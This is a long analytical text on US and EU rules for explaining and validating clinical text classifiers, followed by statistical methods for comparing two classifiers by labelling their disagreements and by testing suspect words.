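The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device when its developer intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some of the software that advises health professionals. To qualify under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software must meet four criteria. First, it must not analyse medical images or signals from tests and sensors. Second, it must work with medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline. Third, it must support a professional's decisions or offer recommendations. Fourth, it must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

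Software that fails this fourth criterion remains a device, so its developer has to meet the FDA's device requirements, which can include a review before sale. Explanation is therefore a condition of the exemption rather than a general duty, and a developer may still be able to sell software that explains nothing by meeting those requirements.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, gives the agency's current reading. The 29 January version replaced one issued on 6 January, with only a minor correction. The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating who the software is for and what input it needs. They should also describe in plain language how it works, what data they used and how it performed in validation studies, so that a professional can judge whether the patients in those data resemble her own. With each of its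 recommendations, the software should show relevant information about the patient and point out anything missing or unexpected in the input.

This information goes to the health professional and covers both the whole system and each individual output. The FDA asks for validation results but sets no minimum accuracy. It does not specify an attribution method, and developers may meet the criterion in other ways.

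One of the FDA's examples comes close to requiring an attribution. An imaginary program reads a patient's record, including the patient's latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and describes its purpose, users and outputs. The FDA would still treat it as a device because the clinician can't tell what information the program takes from the record or the radiologist's report, or which "key variables" influenced the recommendation. The clinician also has no details about whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or about the mix of sites and patients.

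If a classifier learned from free text, a developer could probably show its key variables only by marking words or passages. But this would fix only the third fault. The guidance contains no test of whether the marked words are faithful to the classifier's reasoning, so a plausible but unfaithful explanation could pass.

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion however good its explanations are, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review them. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. In 2022, the FDA dealt with urgency under the third criterion. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the practical approach is unchanged and that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical".

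The exemption assumes that a professional with enough time and information will not depend on the software. That is doubtful, since explanations did not significantly protect clinicians from a biased model in the largest trial that tested this.

### United States: the end of model cards

A separate federal rule covered predictive tools in electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, runs a certification programme for health record software. Certification is voluntary, but providers who treat Medicare patients need certified software to earn higher payments and avoid payment cuts, according to The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

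ONC's HTI-1 rule (2024) set new certification requirements for decision support. Developers of certified software had to disclose how they built, tested and maintained the predictive tools they supplied with it. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) counts 31 required items, which ONC called a "model card". According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026), they included the tool's intended use, patients and users, its known risks, its training data and how the developer validated it on outside data.

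Developers also had to report how well the tool performed on test data from the same source as its training data. They had to give results on data from elsewhere too, or state that these were unavailable. This exception left a serious gap because performance can depend heavily on where the data comes from. Kentucky's first registry classifier, for example, did far better on data from Seattle, where its training reports came from, than on data from elsewhere.

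A model card described the whole tool rather than any single output, and did not have to include attributions. Healthcare Dive reported that developers had to make this information available to "a limited set of identified users", so it was not meant for patients.

ONC has now withdrawn the model card requirement. In December 2025 it proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revising seven. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, removes only 14. It still drops every item required in the model cards, along with a duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). ONC published the rule on 28 October 2026, effective 28 December, or 1 January 2027 for some provisions.

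Developers may still have obligations under customer contracts, FDA requirements and anti-discrimination law, according to The National Law Review. A hospital that wants the performance figures from the old model card can ask for them in its contract.

### European Union: the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, such as a medical device, that needs an independent assessment before sale, or because Annex III of the Act lists its use. Annex III includes sorting emergency patients by urgency.

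Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it, such as a hospital, to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must include the system's accuracy, the metric used to measure it and any known circumstances that could change it. They only have to describe the system's ability to explain its output "where applicable", so a classifier without attributions could comply if the hospital can interpret its labels another way.

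Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which developers must declare in the same instructions. It sets no minimum and does not require competing vendors to use the same test data. Vendor A could measure 96% accuracy on one hospital's reports and vendor B 93% on much harder ones. Both would comply, and a department that picked the higher figure might get the worse classifier.

Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that the people supervising it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and remain aware of automation bias. The article mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account but doesn't require a particular kind, and it doesn't itself require accuracy figures.

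Article 86 is the only one of the four that gives a right to the person affected. If a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that made the decision for an explanation. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but does not have to provide word scores or an accuracy figure. The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III, so it does not apply to a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

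Articles 13 to 15 do not yet apply to high-risk systems. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). The law postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates.

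### European Union: medical devices

The Medical Device Regulation already applies. Its Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in at least class IIa (AboutPharma, *Regolamenti dispositivi*). Some software that interprets laboratory results comes under a parallel regulation on in vitro diagnostics instead. A class IIa device needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale. That requirement also makes AI software of this class high-risk under the AI Act.

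The regulation is mainly about performance. Manufacturers must evaluate the device clinically and list its performance characteristics in the instructions. Users therefore receive information about the device as a whole, but nobody has a right to an explanation of any individual output.

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Rule 11 so that the class of software depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output influences decisions. Software for non-serious situations could drop to class I, where the manufacturer declares conformity itself. It would then no longer be high-risk as a medical device, so Articles 13 to 15 would not apply to it. A cancer alert would probably stay in a higher class.

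A second part of the proposal, which would have a larger effect, would move medical devices to a different section of the AI Act's annexes, so that the high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing organisations, objects that the Council and Parliament had agreed only in May to keep devices fully within the Act. It warns that requirements for transparency, human oversight and robustness would lapse unless the Commission reintroduced them in separate rules. The association's members have an interest here because their business is testing products, but the legal consequence it describes doesn't depend on that.

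Parliament's health committee sided with the Commission on 3 December 2026, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. It backed removing duplicate requirements and asked the Commission for rules tailored to AI devices. The committee's position isn't law, so a vendor planning for August 2028 can't yet know whether Articles 13 to 15 will apply to its product.

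### European Union: the right to ask about an automated decision

Patients have a separate right under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a decision about them by automated means alone and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects.

The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found the customer's credit insufficient. The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, but explaining how far different personal data would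 have led to a different result could be. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

A hospital could use occlusion to give this kind of explanation, telling the patient whether removing the word "carcinoma" changes the label. A list of word scores might not be enough, because it doesn't show which change would have altered the outcome.

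The Court's standard also bears on faithfulness, because the explanation must describe the procedure the organisation actually applied. If a language model wrote a plausible reason for a label afterwards, from the report alone, that reason would not describe the procedure. An accuracy figure would not describe it either, and the Court did not require one.

The right applies only to fully automated decisions, so it doesn't cover a decision that a clinician makes for herself after reading the report. But in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the Court treated the calculation of a credit score as an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply when clinicians follow an alert without checking the report, but this is unsettled.

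None of these rules requires feature attributions. They differ mainly in who receives the information and whether it must include accuracy figures.

| Rule | Who receives the information | What it concerns | Accuracy figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 520(o)(1)(E), as the FDA reads it | Health professional | Whole system and each recommendation | Validation results recommended |
| ONC model card (withdrawn by HTI-5) | Selected users of record software | Whole system | Yes, but results on outside data could be "unavailable" |
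| AI Act, Article 13 | Organisation using the system | Whole system, including how to interpret outputs | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People supervising the system | Its limits and the interpretation of outputs | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Organisation using the system | Whole system | Yes, with no fixed minimum |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected | One decision | No |
| Medical Device Regulation | Users of the device | Whole device | Performance characteristics |
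| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Person whose data were used | One decision | No |

### One classifier, two uses

Suppose a vendor sells classifier A to a cancer registry, where it sorts reports and suggests codes for registrars to check. The registry uses the codes to count cases, not to diagnose or treat anyone, so in the United States the program would normally not count as a medical device. The model card rule would not have applied to it either, unless the vendor supplied it as part of certified record software.

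The position in the EU is much the same. Software for counting cases has no medical purpose for an individual patient, and Annex III does not list it. The GDPR still protects the patient's health data, but a registry code normally leads to no decision about the patient, so the right in Article 15(1)(h) does not apply. The registry therefore has to set its own conditions. American registries already require 97% accuracy, which is stricter than anything in the laws above because it sets a numerical threshold.

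Suppose a hospital installs the same classifier to alert clinicians when a new pathology report describes cancer and nobody has arranged follow-up. The classifier reads text rather than images, so it should pass the first criterion for the US exemption. The FDA counts a written radiology report as medical information, and several of its examples use a biopsy result that a pathologist has confirmed.

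Whether the alert meets the third criterion depends partly on its wording. The FDA accepts alerts that offer options, such as "Consider referral or repeat biopsy." "This patient has cancer" looks more like a specific diagnostic output, which the FDA does not accept under this criterion, although a vendor could argue that the software only repeats what the pathologist wrote. The FDA also says it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

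To meet the fourth criterion, the vendor would have to describe the training reports and validation results, and show the clinician what the alert was based on. Linking to the report and marking the relevant sentence would probably help more than scoring single words, since the clinician could see "no evidence of" beside "carcinoma". If the vendor marketed the alert for emergencies, such as a suspected acute leukaemia that needs treatment within hours, the software would be a device regardless of what it displayed.

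In the EU, the alert would probably already count as a medical device, because it informs decisions about treatment. If the current timetable and scope hold, from August 2028 the hospital will be entitled to the accuracy figures and instructions required by Articles 13 and 15 of the AI Act. The patient would probably have no right to an explanation under Article 86 of that Act, because a cancer alert is not normally an Annex III use. The GDPR probably wouldn't give the patient that right either, as long as a clinician really makes the decision.

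### Should the law require explanations or proof of performance?

The most recent dispute over how much developers should have to disclose was about model cards. ONC justified removing them partly on the grounds that they had not been shown to be clinically useful, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. In the final rule, ONC argues that fewer requirements will make it easier for new developers to enter the market and give providers more products to choose from. The health department estimates that the whole rule will save more than $1.5 billion, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

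Critics objected that buyers would lose information they could not easily get elsewhere. In a letter to ONC, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the model card to a nutrition label. The Regulatory Review called the requirement the first federal transparency rule for predictive AI in certified health records and argued that withdrawing it would weaken oversight.

The requirement had been in force for only about a year when ONC proposed to drop it, which weakens the agency's point about utility because there had been little time for anyone to demonstrate a benefit. Model cards also contained performance results, not only descriptions, so removing them takes away evidence that people on both sides of the wider argument want.

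Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that current explanation methods cannot reliably justify a decision about an individual patient, and that regulators and hospitals should rely on thorough validation instead. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, similarly argues that demonstrated accuracy can justify using software without knowing how it works, just as doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before they understood its mechanism.

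The comparison with aspirin is only partly right, because a drug's chemistry is the same in Seattle and Kentucky, but the wording of pathology reports may not be. One successful trial is therefore weaker evidence for a text classifier than for a drug. This is a reason to require validation in each new setting, but it isn't by itself an argument for explanations.

On the other side, Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* that a good test score is not enough. People need to see how a model reaches its predictions to find flaws like the newsgroup classifier's. She also distrusts explanations added to an opaque model afterwards, because they may be unfaithful. She suggests that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one performs equally well. Such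 a rule would require a model people can understand directly, rather than LIME or SHAP scores. It would be hard to apply to pathology reports if the opaque classifier were a few points more accurate, because the two models would then not perform equally well.

The two sides are partly concerned with different people. A department choosing between A and B would gain more from a duty to report accuracy on outside data than from a duty to mark words, because people have been poor at picking the better model from marked words. A patient who wants to challenge a decision needs to know whether the software got her own report wrong. She cannot work this out from an accuracy of 96%, so she or her doctor needs to know what information the software used from her report.

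## How else can an expert find out which classifier is more accurate?

An expert can run both classifiers on her own department's reports and work out the right label wherever they disagree. Reports that get the same label from both don't help her compare them, because the classifiers are either both right or both wrong. When one labels a report as cancer and the other labels it as no cancer, exactly one is right. A few dozen disagreements can be enough to show which classifier is more accurate if their accuracies differ by several percentage points.

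### Counting the disagreements each classifier wins

Suppose A is right on 90% of the local reports and B on 86%, and they disagree on 10%. Out of every 100 reports, both are right on 83, both are wrong on 7, only A is right on 7, and only B is right on 3. The expert needs to label only the 10 on which they disagree.

McNemar's test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, call the standard test for two classifiers run on the same cases, uses just these reports. If b is the number that only A got right and c the number that only B got right, the test statistic is

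$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If A and B were equally accurate, each disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time. With 47 disagreements, a split of 31 to 16 is significant at the 5% level (the statistic is 4.8), but a split of 30 to 17 is not (3.6).

The number of disagreements needed depends on p, the share that the better classifier wins. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, it is roughly

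$$n = \frac{\left(1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

With p = 0.7 this comes to 47, and the department would find that many in about 470 reports. (The formula in *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator*, an online tool, gives 488 reports, because it allows for chance variation in how many disagreements turn up.)

Testing each classifier on its own random sample would take about 1,030 labelled reports per classifier, or 2,060 in total. The samples need to be that large so that neither classifier is likely to get a much harder one by chance.

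The difference in working time is large. In *Using Large Language Models to Automate Data Extraction From Surgical Pathology Reports*, two reviewers answered twelve questions about each of 84 thyroid reports, averaging 2 and 1.4 minutes per report. At those speeds, one person would need at most about an hour and a half for 47 reports, and between 48 and 69 hours for 2,060.

A department that only has to choose a classifier, without proving it's more accurate, can label fewer disagreements. If it labelled ten, picked the classifier that was right more often and tossed a coin for a tie, it would pick A about 90% of the time.

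### What the arithmetic assumes

The department can count the disagreements before anyone labels a report, since this takes only the two programs' outputs. But it has to guess how often each program will be right when they disagree. If A were still four points more accurate than B but they disagreed on 20% of reports, A would be right in only 60% of the disagreements. The department would then need to label about 194 disagreements, which it would expect to find in about 970 reports.

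Small gaps are much harder to detect. *Natural Language Processing to extract SNOMED-CT codes from pathological reports* compared two classifiers on 1,163 cases from an Italian pathology department. The better one had an accuracy of 0.84 and the other did slightly worse. If two such classifiers were one percentage point apart in accuracy and disagreed on 10% of reports, an expert would need to check about 780 disagreements, from 7,800 reports, for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A department might reasonably stop well before that and choose on price or on the kinds of error each classifier makes.

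Researchers often run tests that are too small. Card and colleagues estimated that a popular test set of 1,725 sentence pairs could reliably detect only gaps of 1.62 points or more, while the improvements that papers claimed on it averaged 0.63. They warn that significant results from small tests tend to exaggerate the gap. With 20 disagreements, for example, a classifier must win at least 15, or 75%, for its lead to be significant. If its true rate of winning disagreements is 70%, it will win that many only 42% of the time, and every significant result will overstate its lead.

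The formula for McNemar's test is an approximation, and *Comparison of ontology alignment systems across single matching task* (2017) gives 25 disagreements as the minimum for using it. With fewer than 25, the department should calculate the exact chance that a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

The reports should also be a random sample of recent ones, mostly from different patients. Five reports on the same tumour will probably repeat the same wording, so they provide less evidence than five unrelated reports. With more than two categories, the classifiers can disagree when both are wrong, and those disagreements don't favour either one. If a fifth of the disagreements were like this, the expert would have to label 59 to get 47 useful ones.

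*Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) uses both McNemar's test and SHAP to compare text classifiers. Using both makes sense because McNemar's test compares only error rates, so two classifiers that make the same number of errors on entirely different reports would get a statistic of zero.

### What disagreements leave out

A split of 33 to 14 shows that A is more accurate than B, but not how accurate A is. The same split could come from accuracies of 90% and 86% or of 60% and 56%. To estimate an accuracy of about 90% to within three points, the expert would need to label roughly 385 randomly chosen reports, including those on which the classifiers agree.

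Labelling disagreements can also give the wrong answer if the department judges each classifier by the laboratory or patient group on which it does worst. *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) shows that labelling disagreements is not enough in this case. In an invented example, two classifiers, C and D, read reports from two laboratories.

| Errors per 100 reports | C | D |
|---|---|---|
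| Laboratory 1, where they disagree | 4 | 1 |
| Laboratory 2, where they disagree | 1 | 3 |
| Laboratory 1, where both are wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Laboratory 2, where both are wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Laboratory 1, total | 4 | 1 |
| Laboratory 2, total | 11 | 13 |

C has the better worst case, with 11 errors against D's 13, although D's seems better judging by the disagreements alone, with 3 errors against C's 4. To find out that C's is better, the expert would have to label some of the reports on which C and D agree.

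Comparing the classifiers on rare categories takes far more reports. If a cancer site accounts for 1% of reports and the classifiers disagree on a tenth of those, 470 reports will probably contain no disagreements about that site, and finding 47 would take about 47,000 reports. A state registry can easily supply that many, and running the classifiers on them costs little, but a small hospital might need years to collect them. In either place, checking disagreements would not reveal cases that both classifiers miss.

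### Choosing among many classifiers

With dozens of candidate classifiers, nearly every report will get different labels from at least two of them, so the expert needs a way to decide which reports to label first. Methods for deciding this are called active model selection.

*All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) presents Model Selector, a method that starts by giving every candidate the same probability of being the best. After each label, it multiplies the probability of every candidate that was right by (1 − ε)/ε relative to those that were wrong, where ε is an assumed error rate for the best model. An ε of 0.1 makes this factor 9. Okanovic and colleagues found that a factor this large could put too much weight on single labels, so larger values of ε often worked better. After each update, the method picks the report whose label should most reduce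 the remaining uncertainty. In tests with more than 1,500 models, it found the best one with up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest rival method, though a typical user should expect a smaller saving.

*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) introduces CODA, a method that also uses agreement among the candidates. Before anyone labels a case, CODA treats the candidates' combined prediction as a provisional answer and uses it to estimate how often each candidate confuses one category with another. It corrects these estimates as people label cases. CODA did better than five other methods on 18 of 26 image and text tasks. More than half the time, it needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one point of the best.

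CODA's failures matter more for pathology. It did worse than labelling random cases on a set of tumour images and on two text tasks in which one category was much more common than the other. On one of the text tasks, the model it chose after 50 labels was within half a point of the best one. After 100 labels, it had switched to a model that gave every sentence the same label and was 56 points worse. Kay and colleagues call these failures exceptional and note that CODA did well on other unbalanced data. But the categories in cancer reports are often unbalanced too, so a department using CODA should at least check how well the chosen model does on the rarer category.

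Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, extend the idea to large language models, whose answers may be whole sentences. Their method picks the question on which the likeliest candidates give the least similar answers. On 23 datasets, it needed 15% to 82% fewer labels than the strongest competing method. Savings can be smaller when people have to judge the quality of generated text. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, still needed about 70% of the test data to get the same result as with the full set.

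None of this helps our department much in choosing between A and B. With two classifiers and two categories, Durmazkeser and colleagues' rule amounts to labelling any report on which the two disagree, which the department can do without special software. CODA's consensus also helps little with two candidates, because there is no majority when they disagree. Kay and colleagues tested CODA on pools of at least nine models.

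### When the expert's labels are wrong

If an expert mislabels a disagreement, she credits the wrong classifier. Random mistakes make the gap between the classifiers look smaller. If she got 10% of the labels wrong, A would appear to be right in 66% of the disagreements instead of 70%, and she would need to label about 75 of them instead of 47.

How often experts make mistakes depends on what they have to decide. The two reviewers of thyroid reports gave the same answer to 999 of 1,008 questions, many of them simple ones such as whether the tumour had invaded blood vessels. Assigning codes is harder. Mayall, Mayall and colleagues (2025) concluded that AI is quicker and more accurate than pathologists at coding pathology reports in SNOMED, a standard vocabulary of medical terms. Pathologists' codes are therefore a doubtful standard for judging a coding program, although a pathologist can understand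 the diagnosis perfectly and still pick the wrong code.

Surgeons seem to have a similar problem. *Large language models for extraction of OPS-codes from operative reports* tested coding on 100 reports of brain tumour operations. Surgeons and professional coders both produced sufficient codes at least 99% of the time. But the coders chose the optimal codes in 94% of cases, while the surgeons had an error rate of 69%, higher than the language models'. A registry should probably ask its trained registrars to settle disagreements about codes, and ask pathologists only when the meaning of a report is unclear.

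Labeling errors do more damage when one of the classifiers shares them than when they are random. Suppose A is right in 33 of the 47 disagreements, but the department saves time by using the codes already on file, which B learned from. In ten of the reports that A got right, the code on file matches B's wrong answer. The count becomes 23 for A and 24 for B, and the department buys the worse program. Kentucky's old labels had this problem, as its classifier had reproduced nearly all the errors that reviewers found in them. The safest approach is to have two people label the disagreements again without seeing the old code or either classifier's answer.

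### Testing a suspicious word by changing it

Careful labels still won't reveal that a classifier relies on an irrelevant cue if the cue happens to work on the local reports. For example, the flawed newsgroup classifier would have been right more often than the other classifier on the held-out posts where the two disagreed. An explanation can lead experts to suspect such a cue, and the department can then test for it directly.

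Suppose LIME keeps marking the name of one laboratory as evidence for cancer in A's explanations. This laboratory handles most of the hospital's cancer surgery, so reports containing its name are often cancer cases. To test whether A depends on the name, the department takes 300 reports containing it, replaces it with the name of another laboratory, and runs both classifiers again. Nobody has to label the reports, because changing the name doesn't change the diagnosis. If a classifier changes its answer for a report, one of its two answers must be wrong.

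Suppose A changes its label on 18 of the 300 reports and B on one. If the name occurs in 30% of all reports, about 1.8% of A's labels depend on it, so A's accuracy could fall by up to about 1.8 points if the laboratory changed its name. With a lead of four points, A would still be the better choice. The department could not have learned this from the explanation alone, because a high score for the name in some reports does not show how many labels would change.

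Replacing the laboratory's name is better than deleting it, since a gap in the text might itself affect the label. If the report also gives the laboratory's address, that has to change too, or A's label may still depend on the laboratory. The department should also make an irrelevant change to the same reports, such as a different reference number, to see how often such a change alters the label.

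Words that carry medical meaning need more care, because replacing "negative" with "positive" in "margins negative" would change what the report says about the patient. A pathologist could instead write "margins free of tumour", which means the same thing. If B labels the original "no cancer" and the reworded report "cancer", the word "negative" caused the error. The department can then search its archive for "margins negative" to see how many reports are at risk of the same error.
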